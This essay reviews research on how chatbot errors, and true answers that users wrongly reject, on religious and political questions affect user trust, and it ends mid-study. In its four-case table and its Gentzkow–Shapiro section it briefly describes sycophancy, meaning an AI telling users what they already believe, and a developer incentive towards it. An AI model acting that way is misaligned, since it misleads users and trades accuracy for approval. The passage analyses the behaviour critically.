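# How AI errors on political and personal questions affect trust

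## Trust, perceived falsehoods and identity-laden questions

AI chatbots give some wrong answers about opening hours and spreadsheet formulas, and also about vaccines, elections and scripture. These errors can lower a user's trust, and one claim is that the size of the loss depends on the subject. Users are said to forgive a wrong opening time, but a single answer they believe false about their politics, religion, ethnic group or health can end their trust in the chatbot. The claim matters most to anyone who wants to offer a chatbot to a group with low trust in AI, in its makers or in the institutions whose findings it reports.

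A practising Catholic might use a chatbot to plan a weekend trip and be told that a 9:10 train leaves at 9:40. The user misses the train and waits an hour for the next one, but keeps using the chatbot, though perhaps not for train times. Later that weekend, the user asks about the history of the priesthood, and the chatbot says that married men commonly served as Catholic priests during the church's first thousand years. The user learned as a child that Catholic priests have never had wives, and so mistakes the answer for a falsehood, possibly a hostile one.

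If the claim is right, the Sunday answer will damage trust more than the missed train will, even though the answer is true and caused the user no practical harm.

### Terms

The wrong train time is a routine error, meaning a mistake on a matter with no bearing on the user's identity. The question about priests is identity-laden, meaning its answer bears on a group, belief or personal trait that the user considers part of who they are. Whether a question is identity-laden depends on the user as well as the question, so the same question would be routine for a student with no religious ties who was revising for a history exam. The answer about priests is also a perceived falsehood, meaning the user believes it is false, whether or not it is.

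Trust is the user's willingness to depend on a source. Zheng et al. (2023), in *When does competence matter?*, use a similar standard definition, a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects something good of the other party. Researchers usually measure trust by survey. Reliance is what the user does, such as following advice, skipping checks or coming back. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people take advice from AI, point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. The Catholic user might give the chatbot a low rating on Sunday night and ask it for a recipe on Monday. Researchers use these terms differently, so a reader has to check what each study measured. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, "reliance"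 is the name of a factor in a questionnaire, which makes it a kind of trust in the sense used here.

Users also differ in how they interpret a failure. They may read it as a lack of ability, which is called a competence violation, or as dishonesty, bias or bad values, which is called an integrity violation. Research on trust between people has long made this distinction. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, write that an honourable person does not intend to exploit your trust, and a competent person would not do so by accident. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2023), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, start from a model in which advice about a risk changes behaviour only to the extent that people trust both the adviser's competence and motives. Some researchers split motives into goodwill and honesty.

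This applies even if a chatbot has no motives, because users can attribute its answer to the company that trained it or to the people who wrote its sources. The user who got the wrong train time probably blames an old timetable, while the user who got the answer about priests may suspect that somebody wanted the church to look bad. On political questions, the suspicion can take the form of perceived slant, the political lean that users, rather than automated tests, see in an answer.

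### Four cases

An answer may be true or false, and the user may or may not believe it, so there are four possible cases. All four can occur when one Catholic user asks about one subject.

| | The user believes the answer | The user disbelieves the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | Accepted truth: "Most Roman Catholic priests today may not marry." | Rejected truth: "Married men commonly served as priests for the first thousand years." |
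| The answer is false | Unnoticed error: "Catholic priests have never had wives." | Noticed error: "The church first required celibacy in the 1560s." |

Errors fill the bottom row and perceived falsehoods fill the right-hand column, so they overlap in only one cell. A chatbot that never made a mistake would still produce perceived falsehoods wherever its users held false beliefs. Better accuracy can even increase the number of perceived falsehoods. If a developer corrects the false statement that priests have never had wives, this user goes from not noticing an error to rejecting a true statement.

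An AI could easily empty the right-hand column by telling users what they already think. This is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. It protects trust by replacing truths that users would reject with errors they don't notice. An honest AI cannot do this, so some perceived falsehoods are a result of honesty. The table also bears on trust repair, meaning anything said or done to restore trust after a failure, because a correction makes sense only if the answer was wrong.

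Raees and Papangelis call it over-reliance when people accept incorrect advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. High trust is therefore not good in itself, since a user who believes everything a chatbot says will miss every error it makes.

Chatbot operators can see whether users dispute an answer more easily than whether the answer was correct. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The transcripts do not establish who was right. A user who writes that the deadline is Monday, not Friday, may be correcting an error or rejecting a true answer. Biswas and Lin counted users as accepting an answer if they carried on without visible objection, but they note that this label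 does not capture private trust.

### The claim in three parts

"One bad answer about religion destroys trust" bundles together several statements that could be true or false separately:

1. Errors outweigh successes. An error lowers trust by more than a correct answer of equal size raises it. The general name for this tendency of bad events to outweigh good ones is trust asymmetry.
2. Identity-laden errors cost more trust than routine errors of equal severity.
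3. The loss spreads and lasts. It carries over to other subjects or other systems, which is called spillover, and it is still there some time later.

In all three parts, "error" has to mean something the user believes is wrong, because users also react to true statements they reject and cannot react to mistakes they don't notice.

If every kind of error outweighed every kind of success by the same factor, part one would be true and part two false. Users could also be furious about an identity-laden error but recover within days, in which case such errors would damage trust more but part three would be false. The main difficulty is the phrase "equal severity" in part two. A wrong drug dose damages trust more than a wrong opening time, but this isn't evidence about identity, because the dose could kill someone. A fair test has to hold the practical stakes fixed and change only what the answer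 means to the user.

### Slovic's trust asymmetry

Part one has the longest research history, which begins with nuclear power. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the risk psychologist Paul Slovic attributed public conflict over hazards to the workings of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that keep destroying trust, rather than to ignorance or irrationality.

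In the supporting experiment, Slovic and colleagues showed people 45 invented news events about a nuclear power plant. Some were good (the plant keeps careful records) and some were bad (inspectors find the records poor). For each event, people said whether their trust in the plant's management would go up or down, and by how much. According to the archived description of the survey, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), they rated each event as though it were the only one.

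Bad events lowered trust more than good events raised it. Slovic's original paper gave only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers, but *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a reanalysis of all the responses. On a scale from −7 to +7, the average bad event scored −4.73 and the average good event +3.07. The effect of bad events was therefore about one and a half times as large, which is a real difference but far too small to suggest that a single bad event destroys trust.

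The effects of individual events also varied widely around the averages. Failing to give to local charities and having a serious accident that was brought under control both barely reduced trust in the managers. The most harmful events included falsified records, a cover-up and an official who lied to the government. They also included drunk employees and a missing emergency plan, so dishonesty doesn't explain all the harm. The large harm from integrity violations seems to give part two weak support, but the events weren't matched for severity, and none of them involved the respondents' identity.

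Slovic offered several reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events tend to be specific incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good ones are hard to single out and count, as in a day of safe operation. Similarly, a chatbot can give a hundred correct train times without any of them being memorable. Bad events also carry more weight as evidence of character, since people need many honest acts to conclude that someone is honest but very few lies to conclude the opposite. Bad news is more believable, too. Siegrist and Cvetkovich, in *Better Negative than Positive?* (2001), found that people trust research reporting a health risk more than research reporting little risk. Finally, distrust reinforces itself because it affects how people interpret later events.

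Later experiments addressed some weaknesses of a survey about imaginary events. Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,973 people in China, using two news stories on the same topic. One group read about a street seller who changes the frying oil every day, another read about a restaurant manager who broke safety rules by reusing old oil, and a control group read nothing. The bad story lowered trust in people in general by 0.43 standard deviations, and the good one raised it by 0.23. Matching the topic makes this a fairer comparison than Slovic's, though changing the oil daily may not be as good as breaking the rules is bad. Even a story about one restaurant manager shifted people's trust in strangers, which is a kind of spillover.

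Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, used money instead of stories. Chinese students could take a safe 10 yuan or gamble on a split that would give them either 15 or 8. The experimenters told some students that a lottery would pick the split and others that a partner would, though the partner was in fact a computer. With a partner, a bad result reduced students' willingness to gamble again by more than a good result increased it, although this difference was only just at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.050). There was no such gap with the lottery. After a bad result, willingness to gamble averaged 4.58 out of 9 when students thought a partner had chosen the split and 6.26 when they thought chance had. The bad result paid 8 yuan in both cases, so the difference plausibly comes from what it seemed to reveal about the partner.

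In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave students descriptions instead of first-hand outcomes, and the asymmetry disappeared. This is somewhat at odds with Slovic's result, since his respondents also worked from descriptions.

### What the critics found

Slovic's result concerns nuclear power, which most respondents may already have disliked, so it has two possible explanations. Negativity bias leads people to give more weight to bad news in general, while confirmatory bias leads them to give more weight to news that fits what they already think. In a sample full of opponents of nuclear power, both biases would produce the same result. To separate them, a researcher has to compare people with different attitudes or choose an industry that people like.

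Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, compared people who trusted the nuclear and food industries with people who did not. The distrustful group showed less trust after both bad and good news. In the nuclear study, they judged bad news more informative than good news. White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, found that only people who already disliked food additives distrusted reassuring messages about them. When the messages were about a vitamin, which people view positively, participants had more confidence in those that matched their prior attitude, and good news changed their view of the risk more than bad news did.

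Of these studies, the additive study is the closest match to the "rejected truth" case in the four-case table. People judged the message by whether it agreed with them, and their attitude to its subject was enough to make them doubt it. Something similar presumably happens to our Catholic user, who had no complaint about the chatbot before asking about priests.

However, prior attitudes only partly explain how people respond to good and bad events. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with firm views for or against it interpreted events in line with those views, as the confirmatory account predicts. For people without strong views, bad events still weighed more than good ones.

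White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, added a distinction between single events and general policies. In their new nuclear study, on a scale from −3 to +3, good and bad policies moved trust almost equally (1.69 and 1.68), but bad events still moved it more than good ones (1.55 against 0.83). In the pharmaceutical industry, which respondents regarded as less risky, good policies had more effect than bad ones. People often cite this work as evidence that trust is sturdier than Slovic thought. That seems right for policies, but the asymmetry held for single events, and a chatbot's wrong answer is a single event.

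The direction of an error also matters. In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) asked how trust would change after managers correctly or incorrectly judged a situation to be dangerous or safe, and either told the public or kept quiet. Being right made surprisingly little difference. Managers who shut down a plant and warned residents because of a faulty alarm gained trust. Trust fell heavily when managers missed a real danger and hid it. So part one of the claim cannot hold for every error. A chatbot that wrongly urges a user to have a harmless mole examined might lose no trust, though nobody in this line of research tested chatbots.

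Evidence on how long a loss of trust lasts is scarcer and of lower quality. Eiser and White describe a survey on nuclear power that Eiser and colleagues happened to send out shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. When they surveyed the same people again afterwards, opinion had moved only modestly against nuclear power, and people's attitudes before the disaster still predicted their attitudes after it very well. James and Marks tracked British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology through a run of food scares. Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, then rose to 50% by 2002, whereas Slovic's theory predicts a slow recovery. However, coverage also became more favourable after 1999, and no harm to health from the technology had emerged, so the rise may reflect three years of better news rather than a quick recovery from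 the bad news.

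## Two models of how one wrong answer changes trust

Opinion surveys taken before and after a nuclear accident or a food scare are too coarse to show how a single error changes trust. Two simple mathematical models can be more exact. In one, the user keeps a running score of the source's successes and failures. In the other, the user treats each error as evidence of what kind of source it is. The models differ on why an error on a question tied to identity might reduce trust more than a routine one, and on whether the loss of trust should spread to other subjects.

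### Trust as a running score

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed the running-score model for people who work with robots. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Good experiences add to α and bad ones add to β. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

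trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight, w_f, to β. The starting values and the weights differ from person to person.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the Catholic user starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so trust is 0.80. A correct answer has a weight of 1 and a routine error has a weight of 3. The wrong train time raises β to 5, and trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62. The chatbot then needs 12 correct answers in a row to get back to 0.80. If the answer about married priests has a weight of 6 instead, trust falls to 8/16, or 0.50, and recovery takes 24 correct answers.

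The number of successes that make up for one failure follows from the formula. If t is the level of trust before the failure, it is:

(w_f / w_s) × t / (1 − t)

At a trust of 0.80, one error takes four correct answers to repair, even if errors and successes have equal weights. At 0.95, it takes 19. Some of the asymmetry between losing and regaining trust can therefore arise without users giving extra weight to bad news, because a user who already trusts a source highly has much more trust to lose than to gain.

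Experience makes the drop smaller. With α = 80 and β = 20, trust is again 0.80, but a routine error with a weight of 3 lowers it only to 0.78. Getting back to 0.80 still takes 12 correct answers.

### How well the running score fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones while an automatic detector warned them of threats in the drones' pictures. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang started from the values and weights that fitted the other 38 people, then adjusted them using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

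The typical prediction error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, although Guo and Yang had simplified both models to use only the detector's record. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did.

The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed as the model predicted, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat and colleagues (2022) found the same three types in a different task. They also reported that disbelievers expected less of automation to begin with.

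The largest of these studies is *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), which fitted the model to 130 people working with a less reliable detector. Overall, they gave failures more weight than successes on average, but this was entirely due to the 25 disbelievers, who gave failures 15 times as much weight (6.48 against 0.43). The 91 Bayesian decision makers gave successes slightly more weight than failures on average (2.21 against 1.88).

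In the fitted model, a single error changes trust very little, even among distrustful people. The disbelievers' average starting values imply a trust of about 0.18, and one failure lowers it by about 0.003. For the sample as a whole, a first failure lowers trust by less than half a point out of 100. These changes are small because the starting values of α and β are mostly in the hundreds. My example with 8 and 2 would describe someone with much less settled expectations.

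Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the changes directly and found larger ones. In their experiment, 75 people tried to recognize pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid, and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points out of 100, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. The loss was largest when wrong advice did harm by leading people to abandon a right answer, and smallest when they ignored it and answered correctly.

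None of these experiments involved identity, and in all of them participants learned whether they or the machine had been right. Chatbot users often get no such feedback.

The running score also leaves the main question open. Giving the answer about priests a weight of 6 and the train time a weight of 3 assumes that errors on questions tied to identity lower trust more, without explaining why. The model also has a single level of trust for everything, so it assumes that an error about priests lowers trust in train times as much as trust in church history, and it can't be evidence that this happens.

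### Trust as a guess about slant

The second model explains the extra weight. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an honest source errs on 5% of all questions, while a slanted source errs on 5% of routine questions but 40% of identity-laden ones. The user starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the chatbot is slanted.

The user can update the suspicion of slant with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The user multiplies the odds of slant by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the error is from a slanted source than from an honest one. For the wrong train time, the ratio is 5% to 5%, or 1, so the suspicion stays at 20%. For a falsehood about priests, the ratio is 40% to 5%, or 8, so odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1 and the suspicion rises to 67%. The same falsehood would raise a suspicion of 50% to 89%.

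A user can therefore reasonably lose a lot of trust after one wrong answer if they believe that some sources are slanted and that slanted sources tend to make their errors on certain subjects. The user doesn't need a bias against bad news or strong feelings about religion.

Trust can recover quickly, but only through correct answers to identity-laden questions. A slanted source answers these correctly 60% of the time and an honest source 95% of the time, so each correct answer multiplies the odds of slant by about 0.63. Five of them undo the damage from the wrong answer, whatever the starting suspicion. The suspicion would stay at 67% if the chatbot only gave a hundred correct train times, or if the user decided never to ask it about religion again.

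A subtler slant would be harder to rule out. If slanted sources erred on only 10% of identity-laden questions, one falsehood would raise the suspicion of slant from 20% to just 33%, but it would take 13 correct answers to bring it back to 20%.

The model also predicts, surprisingly, that more distrustful users lose slightly less trust after one falsehood, though they still end up with less of it, because they have already allowed for a good deal of slant. A user with a 20% suspicion that the chatbot is slanted should expect 88% of its identity-laden answers to be right, and 72% after one falsehood. For a user with a 50% suspicion, the figure falls from 78% to 64%.

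Neither user should change their expectations about routine questions. Both kinds of source get 95% of train times right, so someone who is now fairly sure that the chatbot is slanted has as much reason as before to ask it about trains. Distrust would spread to routine questions only under a further assumption, such as that slanted sources are also careless. If slanted sources erred on 10% of routine questions, one falsehood about priests would lower the expected accuracy of routine answers from 94% to 92%. Users might also be unsure which subjects the slant affects, or refuse on principle to use a source they consider dishonest. Experiments are needed to measure how far distrust actually spreads.

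### Why one lie counts for more than one honest act

In the slant model, one falsehood outweighs four correct answers because of the error rates I chose. People seem to make similar assumptions about character. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people have different expectations about morality and ability. An honest person rarely lies, while a dishonest person tells the truth much of the time because it is often convenient. A lie is therefore much stronger evidence of dishonesty than a true statement is of honesty.

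For ability, the pattern is reversed. A strong chess player can lose to a weaker one on a bad day, but a beginner almost never beats a strong player, so a win is stronger evidence about ability than a loss. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* summarizes the theory as the claim that observers draw firm conclusions about character from immoral acts and about ability from good performances.

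This would explain why the same false answer could reduce one user's trust very little and another's a great deal. A user who sees it as a competence violation can weigh it against many good answers. Those answers offer little reassurance to a user who sees it as an integrity violation, because honest sources hardly ever commit one and a dishonest source would have given most of the same good answers.

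The rule seems to hold better for serious acts than for minor ones. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* examined moderate traits and behaviour in four studies with Italian and American participants. Participants thought a moral person was more likely to act out of character than an immoral one, which is the opposite of what the theory implies for a lie. A slightly unfair choice of words in an answer about the church may therefore reveal less to users than an apparent fabrication would.

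### When the user holds the false belief

The chatbot's answer about married priests was true, but the slant model applies equally to true and false answers. The user can only compare the answer with what they already believe.

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) argue that a rational reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is will rate it more highly when its reports match what the reader expected. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore have a reason to slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The bias is less severe when readers get independent evidence of what happened. A chatbot developer who relies on user ratings has a similar incentive, which is likely to make the chatbot sycophantic.

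How much the user's suspicion should rise depends on how sure the user was. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, that priests never had wives or that they once did, and keep the same error rates and the same 20% suspicion. When the chatbot says that they once did, a Bayesian user should revise two beliefs together:

| Initial certainty that priests never had wives | Certainty after the answer | Suspicion of slant after the answer |
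|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 26% |
| 95% | 72% | 52% |
| 99% | 93% | 63% |
| 100% | 100% | 67% |

After a true answer, a user with a mild belief mostly revises their view of priests, while a user with a firm belief mostly lowers their trust in the chatbot. If the user is completely certain, the true answer damages trust exactly as much as a real falsehood would. All the users in the table reason soundly, but the firm believers start from a false premise, so each additional true answer on the same subject would make the chatbot look worse to them.

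### Reasoning that protects identity

Dan Kahan offers a less charitable explanation in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016). He argues that some factual beliefs become badges of group membership, and that people then unknowingly give evidence whatever weight keeps their beliefs in line with the group's. This is called identity-protective reasoning. In Bayesian terms, the user bases the likelihood ratio on what the group would like to be true.

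Kahan considers this rational in a sense. One citizen's opinion on climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but that citizen could lose friends by holding the wrong opinion. The argument seems weaker for health, where someone who rejects a true answer about a medicine may be harmed by the mistake.

In one of the studies Kahan describes, members of the public judged whether a highly qualified scientist was an expert on a risk such as global warming. Half read that the scientist considered the risk high, and half read that the scientist considered it low. People were more likely to consider the scientist an expert when the scientist's position matched the one common in their own cultural group. Users might judge a chatbot in a similar way, but the result fits both explanations, because Gentzkow and Shapiro's rational reader would judge the scientist the same way.

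Growing disagreement doesn't settle the matter either. In an example of Kahan's, a Democrat and a Republican read a study and agree that it triples the odds that humans are causing climate change. The Democrat's odds rise from 1:2 to 3:2, so the Democrat now thinks it more likely than not. The Republican's rise from 1:100 to 3:100, so the Republican still doubts it. A poll would show the parties moving apart, although both people gave the evidence the same weight.

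Better-designed studies may not solve the problem. According to *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, under one natural model of directional motives, for every person who has them there is a purely Bayesian person who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Under that model, comparing how two groups respond to the same information can't show whether either group has such motives.

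Kahan's solution is to keep the evidence fixed and change what is at stake for the person's identity. In one experiment, some people read about geoengineering, a technological response to climate change that could avoid limits on industry, while others read about the need for tighter emission limits. Supporters of free markets rated the evidence for global warming as stronger if they had read about geoengineering, and opponents of free markets rated it as weaker. Someone who judged evidence only by prior beliefs about the climate would have had no obvious reason to react this way.

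Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment in which a source's message gave no evidence of whether the source was truthful. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and racial discrimination by giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then received a message saying the true figure was higher or lower than that number. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants had to estimate which. Since they considered both directions equally likely, a Bayesian would have ignored the message when judging the source.

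Participants nevertheless rated messages that favoured their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, was larger among stronger partisans, and held up in a replication a year later. Thaler points out that Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory doesn't predict this. The result is good evidence that motives moderately affect trust in a source, beyond the effect of prior beliefs.

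Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order of information instead. A Bayesian should reach the same view of a proposal whether a party's endorsement comes before or after the arguments for and against it. For someone protecting a party identity, an early endorsement should affect how they judge the arguments that follow. The study found no such effect when people only had to evaluate real ballot proposals. But when people had to argue for an assigned side, the gap in support between the two sides was larger if they learned their side before reading the information (nearly 12%) than if they learned it afterwards (about 7%).

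These results are less contradictory than they look. Thaler asked people to judge whether a source was truthful on some of the most divisive subjects in American politics, while Little and Nunnari chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties. Little and Nunnari's result on arguing may matter more for chatbots. A user who asks about priests out of curiosity may weigh the answer fairly at first, but stop doing so after disputing it for three messages.

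Identity-protective reasoning also has limits. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, found that more analytic thinkers ended up closer to the unbiased Bayesian answer, although some researchers had suspected that clever people would be especially good at defending their side. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a national survey that happened to be under way when a video was released during Partygate, the scandal over parties in British government buildings during the Covid lockdowns. Even the governing party's supporters lowered their opinion of the government's performance after the release, which suggests that clear evidence of serious misconduct can overcome loyalty.

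The most direct test for a chatbot would compare Catholics with non-Catholics who are equally sure that priests never had wives and equally suspicious of the chatbot beforehand. If users only infer slant, both groups should lose the same amount of trust when the chatbot correctly says that some priests did. If Catholics lose more, identity accounts for some of the loss. The experimenter could then show both groups independent proof that the answer was right. Users who only inferred slant should regain their trust, while those protecting an identity would have a reason to doubt the proof too.

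## Do value-laden errors cost more trust than routine ones?

Nobody seems to have run that test, or even the simpler one needed to check part two of the claim. In the simpler test, many users would talk to the same chatbot, and researchers would vary whether a question is identity-laden or routine and whether the answer is correct or false, while holding the practical stakes equal.

The case that value-laden errors reduce trust more than routine ones rests on indirect evidence. Researchers have compared selfish robots with clumsy ones, severe mistakes with minor ones, and Black and white users of a voice assistant that misheard them equally often. Not all of the results support the claim.

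### A selfish robot and a clumsy one

If identity-laden errors reduce trust more than routine ones because users see them as signs of slant, then people must punish a machine more for bad motives than for poor skills. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021) designed a computer game to test this in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*. A player and a robot search an area for hidden targets, and the player cannot see what the robot is doing. After each round, the player decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's total or discard it, and only then sees what the robot collected.

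A gold star earns the team 100 points and a red circle loses it 100. A pink triangle also loses the team 100 points but adds 100 to the robot's individual score. In one version of the game, the robot picks up red circles in some rounds, which makes it look incompetent. In the other, it picks up pink triangles in the same rounds, which makes it look selfish.

Both robots lose the team the same number of points at the same moments. A player who cared only about the team's score, and judged the robots only by their records, would have no reason to treat them differently. If anything, the selfish robot does less damage overall, since it takes 100 points for itself while the clumsy one destroys them.

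The team ran the game online with 100 people and reported in 2024 that the selfish robot lost more trust than the clumsy one. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) explains that the online version recorded whether players kept or discarded the robot's score in each of ten rounds, then gave them a questionnaire covering several dimensions of trust. The paper also mentions a weakness in this version, that players had to remember what each of the three shapes did. Anyone who forgot that pink triangles reward the robot would have taken its selfishness for an ordinary mistake, so the measured gap was probably smaller than the real one.

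The game resembles using a chatbot in one useful way, since the player has to decide whether to rely on the robot without seeing it work, much as a user has to decide whether to believe an answer. But the scoreboard reveals the robot's motive, whereas a chatbot has no score, and a user who suspects slant has to infer it. The player also learns the truth after every round, which chatbot users often don't. And a pink triangle has nothing to do with the player's identity. The result is good evidence that people care about a machine's apparent motives even when the damage is the same, but it offers little evidence about religion or politics.

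### Studies in which incompetence did more damage

Work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory suggests the opposite. Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, summarizes nearly three years of research in which a human or robot partner let people down. The partner failed in ability, benevolence (having the other person's interests at heart) or integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). Failures of ability had much stronger effects than the other two.

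*Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) measured people's emotions after the same three kinds of failure and found that ability violations affected negative feelings more strongly than integrity violations did. Using a version of a well-known trust game, Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2022) found that, unsurprisingly, ability violations reduced perceived ability the most.

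The finding about emotions weakens the claim less than it seems to, because feeling bad isn't the same as losing trust. A passenger can be furious about a late train and still catch the same one the next day, and a customer can feel calm about a dishonest mechanic but never go back.

The broader finding in the Air Force report is harder to dismiss. A difference in severity might explain it, but there is no obvious way to compare the severity of failing at a task with that of breaching a principle. The points in the search game solve this problem, though they make the immorality rather artificial.

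Another explanation is that people expect different things of machines than of people. Alarcon reviews research suggesting that people expect automated aids to perform almost perfectly, so an error disappoints them more than a person's error would. This complicates the theory that a failure is weak evidence about ability. People can put a strong chess player's loss down to a bad day, but few would explain a calculator's mistake that way. If users think of a chatbot as something like a calculator, one wrong train time may be strong evidence that it doesn't work. If they think of it as more like a well-read acquaintance, they may overlook the error. Routine errors would then reduce some users' trust much more than others', even when identity plays no part.

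### One explosion with two explanations

The robot in the search game is also somewhat unrealistic, since a robot has no use for points. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) make this objection to several earlier experiments in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. They argue that greed doesn't drive robots and that a more realistic violation is a trade-off that goes against the user. This is closer to what could happen with a chatbot, where a developer might choose a policy on how to discuss the church without wishing Catholics harm.

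In the experiment, 44 students, mostly Dutch, completed two military missions in a world like a video game. A virtual guide led the way and warned of explosives. For half the students the guide was a human soldier, and for the rest it was a four-legged robot. Partway through each mission, an explosion a few metres ahead startled the student but did no harm. A little later, the guide explained what had happened. In one mission, it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time, although it knew this exposed the student to danger.

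The students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity three times per mission, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
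| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before hearing any explanation, the students mainly took the explosion as a sign of incompetence. Their ratings of ability fell by about 1.8 points, while their ratings of benevolence and integrity fell by less than one. If chatbot users react the same way, they will attribute most unexplained errors to poor ability unless something about the error suggests a motive.

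After hearing about the weak sensor, students rated the guide's goodwill and honesty almost as highly as they had at the start. After hearing about the deliberate choice, they rated its goodwill lower than they had right after the explosion. The explosion was the same in both missions, so the difference came from the students' understanding of why it had happened.

The experiment mostly tests how trust recovers, because the explanation came after the first drop. Only the further fall in benevolence, from 3.2 to 2.7, shows that a motive reduced trust again. The explanations also differed in that the guide with the weak sensor admitted it had failed to advise the student correctly, while the guide that made a choice admitted no failure. Kox and colleagues point out that the admission may have worked as an apology. Students' willingness to take the guide on another mission did not differ significantly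 (it averaged 3.0 after the error and 2.5 after the choice), but with 44 people the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### Whether people blame machines for bad motives

In this experiment, the robot and the human soldier fared about equally well. This could support the claim by suggesting that people judge a machine's motives as they would a person's. But both guides were animated characters who spoke a few lines through a headset, and Kox and colleagues suspect that the students interacted with them too little for it to matter whether the guide was a robot or a human.

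Other studies do find a difference. In the emotions study by Alarcon and colleagues, a human's violations of integrity or benevolence reduced positive feelings more than a robot's did, while a robot's violations of ability reduced them more than a human's. The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates against women in hiring than when a person does. They attribute this to people being less inclined to see prejudice in an algorithm.

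On this evidence, the Catholic user might resent the answer about married priests less from a chatbot than from a schoolteacher. That would weaken but not remove the main reason for expecting identity-laden errors to damage trust more than others. Bigman compares a machine with a person who does the same wrong, whereas part two of the claim is about two different errors by the same machine. An algorithm that discriminates could provoke less outrage than a bigoted manager and still lose far more trust than an algorithm that misfiles an application.

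Reactions to an error also depend on whom the user sees behind the chatbot. Users who already believe that its makers look down on people like them can readily suspect those makers of prejudice, whereas someone who thinks of the chatbot as a neutral calculator has nobody to suspect. Many of the distrustful populations for whom the claim matters most hold this belief about the makers, so outrage among the general public may be a poor guide to how they will react.

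### What an ordinary error costs

Judging whether an identity-laden error reduces trust more than a routine one requires a baseline. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful one. The researchers showed 364 people 14 images and an AI classifier's verdict on each. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media.

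Most participants saw the classifier make one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either severe or minor, based on ratings collected beforehand from 117 other people. It came on the first image, the last, or somewhere in between. Comparison groups saw no mistakes. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

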